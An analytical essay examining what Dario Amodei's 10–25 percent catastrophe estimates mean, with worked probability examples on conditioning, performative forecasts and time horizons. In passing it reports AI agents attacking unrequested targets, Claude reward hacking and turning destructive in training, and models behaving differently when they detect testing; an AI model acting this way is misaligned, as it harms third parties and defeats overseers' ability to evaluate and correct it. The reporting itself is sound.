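Taken literally, this means that somebody develops the technology and it goes fine. That should leave a third possibility, that nobody ever develops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance nobody develops it and a 75 percent chance that somebody does and it goes fine. If only the technology can cause catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is the remaining 15 percent. The risk given development is that 15 percent divided by the 90 percent chance of development, or 16.7 percent.

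Amodei's 2023 percentages sum to 100, so they leave no probability for a world in which powerful AI is never built. He must have assumed it would be built, either because he considered that certain or because he had set the alternative aside. He must have done the same in 2025, because he expects powerful AI to cure diseases and would hardly describe a world without it as going "really, really well."

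In Amodei's case, it makes little difference whether he thought the development of powerful AI was certain or simply assumed it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls the technology's progress inexorable and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He made the same point to Chang in his remark about new companies filling the void. If development is certain, the risk given development and the unconditional risk are the same number. If he privately thought it only 95 percent likely, they would differ by little more than one percentage point. A listener who thinks powerful AI may well never arrive should scale his figure down, but the result would be the listener's own forecast.

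The objection to this reading is that "this technology" may not mean powerful AI. AI already existed in October 2023, and Amodei could have meant only that people keep developing it. His 10 to 25 percent might then include a catastrophe caused by misuse of a system well short of powerful AI, and it wouldn't assume that AI reaches any particular level.

The 25/75 split leaves out a middling future that Amodei himself describes in Chang's film, so it would be easy to read too much into a word like "developed". He thinks AI could bring "very fast GDP growth" together with high unemployment, or a lot of low-wage jobs and high inequality. That future would be neither a civilization-scale catastrophe nor one that goes "really, really well". If he considered it when VandeHei asked for his number, he had to count it on one side or the other.

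Having only two categories could change what the number means. Suppose a speaker, given time to think and three categories, would put 15 percent on disaster, 30 percent on a mixed result and 55 percent on a very good one. On stage he has only two categories, so he counts a third of the mixed outcomes as bad and the rest as good, which gives 25 and 75 percent. His estimate for an actual disaster would be ten points lower than the quoted figure.

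Amodei also treats some of his other numbers as rough. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of the Bloomberg interview, he told Chang that his well-known prediction about white-collar jobs had only ever been "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". Axios reported that he had warned of the same prediction at the Washington summit that "you can't be sure" when an exponential is moving very quickly. If his 25 percent is a similarly rough, conversational figure, he probably didn't decide what safety policy to assume before giving it. He was most likely taking the technology's arrival for granted and saying how worried he was about the future he expected.

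### Forecasts that change what they predict

A more theoretical objection to calling any such figure an unconditional forecast is that Amodei's listeners can act on what he tells them, as he wants them to, and their actions may change the risk.

A **self-defeating prophecy** is a prediction that proves false because people acted on it. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the warnings were mistaken or successful. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people acted on it, as when customers hear a rumour that their bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Machine-learning researchers use the term **performative prediction** for any prediction that influences the outcome it is about. For example, when a navigation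 app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it up.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made a related argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Axios. He said he was optimistic about p(doom) although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. In effect he gave two estimates, neither with a number: a high one for the danger if nobody rallies, and a lower one for what will actually happen. His argument depends on people seeing the danger while they still have time to act, which is harder with a technology that often surprises its own makers. If the argument holds, the risk given weak action is probably much higher than the unconditional risk, so it matters which of them Amodei was giving.

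An estimate of "25 percent" could lower the risk if it leads people to act, or raise it if it persuades them that acting is pointless. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that most people with a high p(doom) think the world could prevent a catastrophe but won't, while everyone else takes them to mean that it can't. Listeners might then give up on stopping an entirely preventable disaster.

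Amodei plainly hopes for the first. According to the Axios story on the 2025 figure, he said that being realistic about the dangers of AI is key to a good outcome. In the extended Bloomberg interview, he said that warning about jobs is important because "that's how we can respond", and that his message was "definitely not" that doom is coming.

Can a warning with that purpose be an unconditional forecast as well? It can, provided that the speaker allows for the effect of speaking. Return to the forecaster who put the risk at 5 percent with strong action and 40 percent with weak action. Suppose that if she keeps quiet, the chance of strong action is 3/7, so that the risk is 25 percent. Suppose also that every percentage point of risk she announces makes strong action one percentage point more likely. Each extra point of strong action takes 0.35 points off the risk, so if she announces a risk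 of *q* percent, the risk becomes

25 − 0.35*q*

If she announces 25 percent, people respond and the risk drops to about 16 percent, so her forecast is too high once they hear it. If she foresees this and announces 16 percent, they are less alarmed, and the risk is about 19 percent. Her forecast *q* is right only if it equals the risk after people respond to it, which is 25 − 0.35*q*. Solving for *q* gives 25/1.35, or about 18.5 percent.

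Amodei would not have done this calculation on stage, and he hardly needed to. In the example, a single announcement by the forecaster changes how the whole world acts. If Amodei's answer to VandeHei made strong action one percentage point more likely, which would be a large effect for a few seconds of conversation, the risk in the example would fall from 25 percent to 24.65 percent.

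## Checking the figures against his essays on avoidable risk

Amodei attached no conditions to the percentages he gave in 2023 and 2025. In his essays, he makes many conditional claims about how AI will turn out but gives hardly any numbers. He also insists that people can reduce the danger by acting well, so a reader could easily conclude that his 25 percent was the risk if people act badly.

He talks the same way in some interviews. At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether humanity would get through this period without destroying itself. According to a podcast transcript from the World Economic Forum, he replied that this was a risk we could address "if we all work together", but that something might go wrong if companies raced ahead and built AI poorly, without guardrails. Four months earlier, VandeHei had asked him nearly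 the same question using the term p(doom), which calls for a number, and he gave one without adding an "if". The wording of the questions may explain the difference better than any condition he had in mind.

### The "grim cosmic dice"

His plainest statement on the subject is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), where he recalls how he decided whether to work on AI. He had trained as a biologist, joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medicine, and was working on its risks by 2016. Some people at the time, he writes, imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagreed because he thought people's actions could change the risk.

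Amodei argues that whether a criminal can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI may also be one of the best defences against badly built AI. He concludes that nobody can bring the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

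If he remembers correctly, he already held this view when he gave both estimates. People's memories of why they chose a career are not very reliable, especially in an essay defending the company they went on to found. But seven months before the Bartlett podcast, Anthropic expressed much the same idea in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that catastrophe might be a plausible outcome of advanced AI and that a large enough scientific effort might still prevent it.

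Amodei told VandeHei that he hated the term p(doom). He may have objected because asking for somebody's p(doom) makes it sound as if people can no longer affect the outcome. This is a guess, and he may simply dislike the word "doom".

### A changeable risk can still have one probability

The chance that a house burns down depends on whether the owners leave candles burning when they go to bed. Their insurer still charges a single premium, based on one probability that allows for both careful and careless evenings. The insurer can agree that a fire is entirely up to the owners without changing the premium.

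Amodei's percentages could work the same way. Somebody who believes in the cosmic dice thinks the chance of catastrophe is the same whatever people do. The forecaster in the earlier invented table rejects the dice, since her risks ran from 5 to 65 percent depending on the amount of safety work, and her overall forecast was 25 percent. A believer might put the risk at 25 percent for every course of action, so both would have given VandeHei the same overall number if he had asked them.

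So the November essay doesn't show that the spoken figures were conditional. Amodei can believe that the risk depends on what people do without his estimate assuming that they do any particular thing. But the essay does show why it matters whether his figures were conditional. Because he thinks action can change the risk, his conditional and unconditional probabilities could be far apart, whereas they would be equal for someone who saw the outcome as a roll of the dice.

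The essay also makes it very hard to read 25 percent as the risk if people make the right choices. Amodei calls that risk "very small", and he told Emily Chang in the Bloomberg film that 25 percent was too high. Unless he changed his mind in between, the 25 percent must either include the possibility of wrong choices or assume them. *The Adolescence of Technology* supports this conclusion. Amodei wrote there that "if we act decisively and carefully" the risks can be overcome, and that he would even call our odds good. He had warned a few pages earlier that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", so it would be a mistake to turn "good" into a number.

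Another remark in the same essay slightly supports reading the 25 percent as the risk if nobody does anything more. Amodei rejects the claim that danger is inevitable "or even that something will go wrong by default", and "by default" most naturally means without any special effort to prevent it. On the 25 percent reading, he would have to see a 75 percent chance of a very good future even if safety work stopped growing, which is a little less odd from someone who doesn't expect disaster by default. But his remark was only about AI systems that act against human wishes, and the essay covers four other kinds of danger, including terrorism and dictatorship. A person can also deny that disaster is the default and still think it 45 percent likely.

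### How much human failure the figure implies

If Amodei's 25 percent is unconditional and his "very small" risk is 2 percent, we can work out how likely he must think it is that people get things wrong.

Write *m* for the chance that people fail to make the right choices, and *w* for the risk of catastrophe, in percent, if they fail. The unconditional forecast is the average of the two cases:

25 = 2(1 − *m*) + *wm*

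Solving for *m* gives 23/(*w* − 2). Since *w* can't exceed 100, *m* is at least 23/98, or about 23.5 percent. If the wrong choices are less likely to cause a catastrophe, people must be more likely to make them for the average to reach 25. If *w* is 50, *m* is 23/48, or about 48 percent. If *w* is 25, *m* is 100 percent, meaning people would be certain to make the wrong choices.

The 2 percent is an assumption, since Amodei gave no number, but the answer doesn't depend on it very heavily:

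| Risk left by the right choices | Least possible chance of failing to make them | Chance of failing if failure is catastrophic half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 2% | 23.5% | 48% |
| 5% | 21% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

The low end of his 2023 range implies a much lower chance of failing to make the right choices. If the overall risk is 10 percent and the right choices would leave a 2 percent risk, the chance of failing to make them is at least 8 percent, or about 17 percent if failure leads to catastrophe half the time.

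A bigger weakness is that the sum combines a number from September 2025 with a phrase from November 2026. Amodei may have changed his mind about either in those 14 months, and his policy demands had grown by the end of them. In 2025 Anthropic was supporting laws that made AI companies disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and governments to have the power to block a release. In November he added speed limits on AI that builds better AI. People are more likely to fall short of the right choices if those choices require more, so the phrase may set a higher bar than he had in mind when he gave the number on stage in Washington.

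The two statements may not be about the same event either. The choices he lists in November mostly concern misuse and loss of control, but things could also go "really, really badly" through mass unemployment or a dictator with an army of drones. If better safeguards and training do little to prevent those outcomes, 2 percent is too low for the overall risk.

It would also be unfair to read the 23.5 percent as a measure of recklessness, because a company can fail to make the right choice without being reckless. It might choose a training method that every expert considers careful and find out too late that it was a bad one.

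Amodei's writing suggests that he could easily think failure is that likely. In January 2026 he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain, and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that in the same month he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. President Trump was easing the ban on them at the time, so in Amodei's opinion the government was making a wrong choice. In his June essay Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and worries that their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Later in that essay he is more cheerful and finds policymakers unusually open to acting. Still, someone who writes like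 this could put the chance of serious failure at one in four, or even one in two, without contradicting himself. An unconditional 25 percent fits the essays well enough without supposing a hidden condition.

### Slowing down as one of the choices

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay before the one about dice, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He thinks that if this gave developers even an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they used the time on alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

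He doesn't say what the risk would be reduced from or to. An overall estimate of 25 percent could, for example, combine a 30 percent risk if nobody slows down, a 10 percent risk if they do, and a one-in-four chance that they do. His claim is about the gap between the two conditional risks, and a forecaster can believe that gap is large whatever her overall estimate is.

But the essays suggest how much weight Amodei would have given a slowdown when he made his estimates. He writes that the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about how dangerous ones might misbehave. As late as January 2026, he called stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He allowed only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would use export controls to gain a lead over their rivals, then give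 up some of that lead to proceed more cautiously.

Amodei presumably thought a real slowdown was very unlikely when VandeHei asked for his number in September 2025. His forecast, even if it was unconditional, would then have been almost the same as an estimate for a world that doesn't slow down. With the invented risks of 30 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, a 5 percent chance of a slowdown gives an overall risk of 29 percent, only one point below the no-slowdown figure. The two kinds of estimate can be hard for outsiders to tell apart because an unlikely slowdown barely changes the average, even if it would greatly reduce the risk.

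### Good news and greater effort

An unconditional forecast can fall because the forecaster learns that safety work is going better than expected, or because people decide to do more safety work. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both sound like progress on safety.

The forecaster in the earlier table gives a 40 percent chance that safety work stays at about its present level. Suppose researchers report that current methods work better than she had thought, and she lowers her estimate of the risk at that level from 25 to 15 percent. Her unconditional forecast then drops from 25 to 21 percent, even though nobody has decided to do anything differently.

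Suppose instead that the researchers report nothing new, but governments pass strong laws. The forecaster raises the chance of far more safety work from 40 to 60 percent and lowers the chance that the work stops, from 20 percent to 10, which leaves 30 percent for the present level. Her unconditional forecast drops to 17 percent, but her estimate for the present level of effort stays at 25 percent because she has learned nothing about how dangerous that level is.

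This would be a good way to tell which kind of estimate someone is giving. If the number goes down as soon as a law passes, it was probably unconditional. The test is hard to apply to Amodei because he describes changes in the risk with words like "greatly" and "very small" rather than numbers.

Both kinds of change appear at the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei thinks there is "now a good chance" that the existing work of thousands of safety researchers will produce results in time to matter. Soon afterwards he calls for more effort, writing that "we will need to step up our efforts if we want to succeed". He seems to think the research is promising but won't be enough on its own. Elsewhere in the essay he says he is most worried about society's rules and about the least responsible companies.

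The news in September 2026 was that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei concluded that a more capable group with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and the incident was one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown. Learning about the incident would raise an unconditional forecast, while a slowdown, if companies agreed to one, would lower it. Readers therefore can't tell from his proposal which way his own estimate moved.

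Anthropic's 2023 document treats the difficulty of the problem as an open question and describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient to make advanced AI do what people intend, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

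Anthropic gave no probabilities for these, but invented ones show what evidence can do:

| Scenario | Chance that it is the true one | Risk of catastrophe if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| **All scenarios** | **100%** | | **25%** |

If researchers ruled out the pessimistic scenario, the remaining 10 percentage points of risk would be spread over the remaining 80 percent of the probability. The forecast would fall by half, to 12.5 percent, even though nobody had made AI safer. If they confirmed the pessimistic scenario instead, the forecast would rise to 75 percent. The original 25 percent already included both possibilities.

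The risk still depends partly on luck, because nobody chooses whether advanced AI is controllable. That is already settled but unknown, and people can choose only what they do before and after they find out. In a pessimistic scenario the right choice would be not to build the technology, so Amodei's claim that the right choices make the risk very small could be true even there. But he thinks that choice is out of reach. In November he called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but by his account other companies would soon fill the gap. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Careful development can therefore make the risk very small only if the pessimistic scenario is unlikely.

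### Whether the right choices would be enough

Amodei's critics think he hasn't justified that assumption. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei doesn't argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job "so much as assert it". He thinks Amodei has no choice but to assume this, because Anthropic builds powerful AI in the hope that its competitors will copy its safety practices, and that only makes sense if good practices and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

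Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by making mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he considers even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

This criticism of the November essay seems right. Amodei lists things the risk depends on, such as safeguards and careful training, but it doesn't follow that getting them right makes the risk very small. Similarly, whether a patient survives a difficult operation depends on the surgeon, but half of the best surgeon's patients may still die from it.

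Amodei says more in his January essay, where he responds to the old argument that training an AI system on a wide variety of tasks will teach it to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. He replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training data instead of pursuing one narrow goal. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the probability of disaster is very small.

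His better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Amodei reports that Claude cheated, decided it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic then asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the training environments, and the other destructive behaviour stopped. The researchers found a simple solution to a strange and worrying problem by studying a real model, which is what one would hope to see if careful work can make AI safe.

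Amodei explains why this isn't enough. He thinks the training process probably contains a vast number of similar traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. Tests may miss them, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Fixing known problems is therefore good evidence that those problems are under control, but much weaker evidence about any that researchers have missed.

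He ends the essay with a different kind of reason, which is that humanity has a way of finding the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute". The LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* jokingly compares this to the luck of Inspector Clouseau. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. The right choices may still exist, but it would be hard to claim that Anthropic already knows what they are.

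If the critics have a point, the 2 percent in the calculation is too low. Suppose careful development has a one in ten chance of not working and leaving a 75 percent risk, and otherwise leaves a 2 percent risk. The average risk with careful development is then 9.3 percent, and an unconditional 25 percent implies at least a 17 percent chance of human failure instead of 23.5 percent. If careful development leaves a 25 percent risk on average, the minimum chance of human failure falls to zero. If it leaves more than that, 25 percent is too low as an unconditional forecast.

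## Working out what period the figures cover

The published quotations of Amodei's estimates, including the "maybe 10% or 20%" that Oreskovic reported in July 2023, don't give an end date, and neither do longer transcripts. When Emily Chang read the 10 to 25 percent estimate back to him in June 2026, neither of them mentioned a period. The published summary of the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, adds only that he thinks Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it.

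Readers therefore have to infer the period from what Amodei said elsewhere about when powerful AI and its dangers would arrive. Those remarks suggest he meant the years around the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that is, but they are indirect and don't show how long he thinks the danger will last.

The title of the 2023 episode, "AI Predictions Through 2030", doesn't establish what period the estimate covers, because The Logan Bartlett Show chose it for the whole conversation. The chapter on predictions is about 2024, and a four-minute chapter on open-source models separates it from the chapter on catastrophe.

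### Three candidate periods

The simplest possibility is that the figures cover a fixed number of years or run to a fixed date. If Anyone Builds It quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was asked for her chance of dying from AI before 2100. She remarked that 2100 is very far away, then answered "like 20 percent or something". Evan Hubinger's estimate also covers a fixed period, the next decade.

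The period could also start with an event. Paul Christiano's 20 percent chance that most humans die covers the ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, guessed at the risk "within a year of something like human level AI" and said it was maybe 5 percent, or maybe 50. On this **transition** reading, Amodei's period would start with the arrival of powerful AI, when models first become capable of enormous harm, and end when society has either adjusted to them or failed to.

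Finally, there may be no limit at all. Emad Mostaque said that his coin toss was for "an undefined time period".

Krakovna's date came from her interviewer, whereas VandeHei apparently gave Amodei none.

### What each period means for a single year

The **hazard rate** is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose it is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 25 percent, the chance of getting through is 75 percent, so

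(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.75, which gives *h* = 1 − 0.75^(1/*n*)

A 25 percent chance of catastrophe over five years comes to 5.6 percent a year. Dividing 25 by five gives 5 percent, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier years.

| Period | Yearly hazard if the total is 10% | Yearly hazard if the total is 25% | Chance of catastrophe in the first five years if the total is 25% |
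|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 75 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

The assumed period affects the yearly risk far more than the choice between the two ends of Amodei's 2023 range. Raising the estimate from 10 to 25 percent multiplies the yearly risk by a little under three, while shortening the period from 75 years to five multiplies it by almost fifteen. For a legislator who wants to know how dangerous the next five years are, 25 percent could mean a one-in-four chance of disaster if it covers five years, or about one in fifty if it covers 75.

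The risk can't be spread evenly if there is no time limit, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually adds up to near certainty. At the 75-year rate in the table, the chance of a catastrophe passes 50 percent after about 180 years and 90 percent after about 600. Anyone who gives 25 percent for all time must think that the danger eventually fades, leaving a 75 percent chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe. That is close to the transition reading, so a person who says "ever" and a person who says "during the transition" may not disagree about much, unless one of them expects a second dangerous period centuries later. Nothing Amodei has said suggests that he was thinking that far ahead.

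The 75 percent half of his 2025 answer is hard to reconcile with a short fixed period. If the forecast covered five years, he would have been giving a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well" by September 2030, and no chance that it would still be too early to tell. He is optimistic about how quickly AI could bring benefits, but probably not that optimistic. His answer makes more sense if he was thinking of how AI eventually turns out.

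### What he expected in 2023

When Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risks from AI at the Fortune conference in July 2023, Amodei sorted his worries into three groups, according to Oreskovic. The short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed. The medium-term risks would come "in a couple years", when models knew enough science, engineering and biology to help people do very bad things. The long-term risks would come from models with agency, which act in the world instead of only producing text. Such models might become too autonomous for people to stop or control, and existential risk was the extreme form of that worry.

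Amodei gave a rough date for the medium-term risks but none for the long-term ones. He said only that the existential risks were "not going to happen tomorrow" and lay "at the end of that exponential". The "exponential" is his term for the way AI's abilities keep multiplying as companies put more computing power into it. Its end is a level of capability, and a forecaster can be confident about what happens at that level without knowing what year AI will reach it.

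Amodei gave his "maybe 10% or 20%" in the same conversation, so this is the best evidence of what period he had in mind that year. It isn't conclusive, because Kahn had moved on to asking whether Amodei was an optimist or a pessimist, and "this will go wrong" could also include the medium-term dangers.

Later that month, Amodei told the US Senate that AI models might be two to three years from making large-scale biological attacks possible. The following week, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to explain. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent about six months with leading experts on biological attacks, going through every step an attacker would need to complete. Information on some steps could be found with a web search. Other steps depended on knowledge scattered across textbooks, or on laboratory experience that nobody writes down. The models of the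 time mostly couldn't supply this knowledge, but sometimes they could, and comparing them with older models suggested "a real problem" in two or three years. He wasn't sure, and said it "could be 50-50".

In that testimony, Amodei was estimating when a danger would begin, so we can't use it to work out when the period covered by his 2023 figure ends. If anything, the testimony shows that the figure must cover more than two or three years, because one of the dangers he worried about most would only just have begun by then.

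Patel also asked when AI would reach roughly human level. Amodei thought that in two or three years a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a "generally well educated human". He thought the main thing that could prevent this was a deliberate slowdown for safety. He suspected that such a model would not yet be existentially dangerous, and he found the timing beyond that point "a little murky".

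Earlier in the interview, he had listed several thresholds: an alignment disaster, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, AI taking over research, and AI matching the economic output of an average person. He suspected they would "all come within a few years", which could mean within a few years of 2023 or of one another. Either way, he was estimating when AI would reach certain capabilities, and he expected the most dangerous ones to come after models that could pass for an educated person.

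His remarks over the next year or so support this. In April 2024, Ezra Klein told his listeners that Amodei expected the kinds of systems people know from science fiction in two to five years, according to Metacast's transcript of the episode, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* That November, Hays (2024) reported in Fortune that Amodei considered current models "not smart enough… not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk. Thirteen months had passed since the Bartlett podcast, so he evidently thought the risk of an AI catastrophe in the first year after it had been tiny. If he had meant 25 percent spread evenly over five years, the risk in the first year would have been 5.6 percent.

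Around the same time, he discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024). He said the most serious risks didn't exist yet but were "coming at us so fast". Anthropic tests each new model for signs of these risks, and calls the stages of its safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-3 the main worry is that people will misuse the model, and ASL-4 adds the worry that the model might deceive the people testing it. Asked when ASL-3 would arrive, he said he wouldn't be surprised if it came the next year and would be "very surprised if it was like 2030". This was again a guess about when a capability would arrive. The policy itself sets no dates, because its precautions depend on what the models can do.

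### What he said in 2025 and 2026

Seven weeks before the Washington summit, Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology podcast asked Amodei why his timeline was so short. Amodei replied that "it really depends what you mean by timeline", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He called "AGI" and "superintelligence" meaningless terms and said he believed in the exponential. He was fairly confident about how the technology would progress, but much less so about when companies would adopt it or when it would produce medical cures.

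Somebody with these views would find it hard to predict when a catastrophe would happen, because that depends on society as well as on technology. Amodei might have a decent idea of when models could help a terrorist carry out an attack, but very little idea of when a terrorist would attempt one.

In the same interview, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years at "maybe 20 or 25%". His warning about white-collar jobs also had a time limit, of one to five years. He evidently attaches dates to his predictions when he has them in mind, which is some reason to think he had no particular number of years in mind when he answered VandeHei. It is not a very strong reason, because VandeHei had asked for his p(doom), which people usually give without a date.

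The readings also give different figures if AI progress might stall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25 percent chance of a stall that delays powerful AI by more than ten years, and that powerful AI brings a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, all of it soon after it arrives. If, without a stall, it arrives early enough for that risk to fall within ten years, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 0.75 × 25, or about 19 percent. The risk from the transition is still 25 percent, because a stall only postpones the transition.

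*The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay, states the transition view most clearly. It begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is entering a similar "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He contrasts it with a later "adulthood", in which people have dealt with the risks and use powerful AI with skill and compassion.

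A rite of passage has a beginning and an end, so the phrase fits a forecast about how a transition turns out better than it fits a constant yearly risk. Amodei also writes that powerful AI is the level of AI that "raises civilizational concerns for me". His 2023 figure was for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, so the two statements are probably about similar dangers. He adds that the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023, which means he doesn't think the risk is the same every year. He says powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but "could also be considerably further out".

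He used similar language in the extended Bloomberg interview that June. He told Chang that a century's worth of scientific and medical progress would follow "if we can get through this", and that he increasingly thought people would get through it.

The essay came out four months after the 2025 figure and more than two years after the 2023 one, which weakens this evidence, because Amodei could have come to see AI as a rite of passage only after giving both numbers. But he had already put existential risk at the end of the exponential in July 2023, and the headline of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview, is his remark "We are near the end of the exponential". If he meant the same thing by the phrase both times, the dangerous part, which he had once described as some way off, was close by 2026.

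### How far the evidence goes

All this favours the transition reading fairly strongly over a period of two or three years, which would end before most of the danger Amodei expected. It also favours the transition reading over a period of about 75 years, since he has never shown signs of thinking on that scale when discussing AI. The no-limit reading is harder to exclude, but it is nearly equivalent to the transition reading if the danger eventually passes.

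The evidence against an unspoken "in the next ten years or so" is much weaker, because Amodei expects powerful AI soon. At Davos in January 2026, while discussing how quickly AI could speed up its own development, he said he found it "very hard to see how it could take longer" than a few years, according to a transcript on Versolexis. On that view, the transition and the next ten years largely overlap, so his remarks can't easily show which period he meant, and he may not have chosen between them.

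The difference matters more to listeners who don't share his expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. A listener might trust Amodei's judgement of the danger but think there is only a 10 percent chance that anybody builds powerful AI in the next ten years. If he meant that the risk is 25 percent once it arrives, her estimate for those ten years should be at most about 2.5 percent, ignoring the risk from weaker systems. If she quotes him as giving 25 percent for the next decade, she is adopting his timeline as well as his estimate of the danger, probably without noticing.

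### When the danger comes in a burst

An even spread is a convenient way to compare periods, but it badly misdescribes a danger that arrives with a particular technology. Suppose a forecaster expects three quiet years with a hazard of 0.5 percent each, followed by five dangerous years at 5 percent each, while powerful AI spreads and people learn to live with it. After that, she expects the hazard to drop to 0.1 percent. (The numbers are again invented.) Over 25 years, her total is about 25 percent. This is how it builds up, compared with the same total spread evenly:

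| By the end of | Danger in a burst | Danger spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Year 8 | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Year 25 | 25.1% | 25% |

The forecaster places nearly all of the risk in the first eight years. A listener who heard only "25 percent over 25 years" and assumed an even spread would place about a third of it there. He would also be too reassured by a quiet start, since the forecaster expected the first three years to be quiet anyway.

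Amodei told Kantrowitz that people are bad at judging exponential growth. He pointed out that something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth of the way there two years before it happens. A danger that depended on AI's abilities could grow similarly and seem remote until shortly before it arrived.

Uncertainty about when the burst will come makes the yearly estimates smoother. If the forecaster didn't know whether the five dangerous years would start in year 4 or year 14, she would have to divide their risk between the two periods, and no single year's estimate would be very high. The danger would still fall within only one of those five-year periods.

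### When the forecast could be scored

Surgeons often give patients forecasts of this kind. A surgeon can tell a patient that he has a 2 percent chance of dying from an operation without naming a date, and the forecast stays the same if the hospital postpones the operation until next year. Nobody can check the forecast until he has had the operation, or at all if he cancels it. Hospitals often count deaths within 30 days of surgery, because otherwise it would be unclear when a patient had survived it.

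A forecast about the AI transition has the same features but no 30-day rule. Christiano set his own limit of ten years, so if somebody builds AI in 2030 that makes human labour obsolete, readers can score his estimate in 2040. Amodei hasn't said how long the rite of passage lasts. It might end within a few years of powerful AI arriving, or last for decades until governments bring the technology under control.

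It may not be obvious when the transition has started, and reasonable people could date it to different years. By Amodei's definition, powerful AI surpasses top experts, acts on its own, and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. Its developers can also run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Systems could meet some of these conditions years before the others. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models reach the human range at different times for different tasks.

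A catastrophe could settle the forecast at any time, but without one the question stays open until the transition is over, and people may never agree that it is. A sceptic could fairly complain that this makes it very hard to hold Amodei accountable for the estimate.

His predictions about the technology are easier to check. The "two or three years" he gave Patel for a model that could pass for an educated person ended in August 2026, and his two-year window for a stall in progress ends in July 2027. He told Kantrowitz that if the models stopped improving, everything he was saying would seem "totally silly", everyone would make fun of him for his warnings, and he was fine with that.

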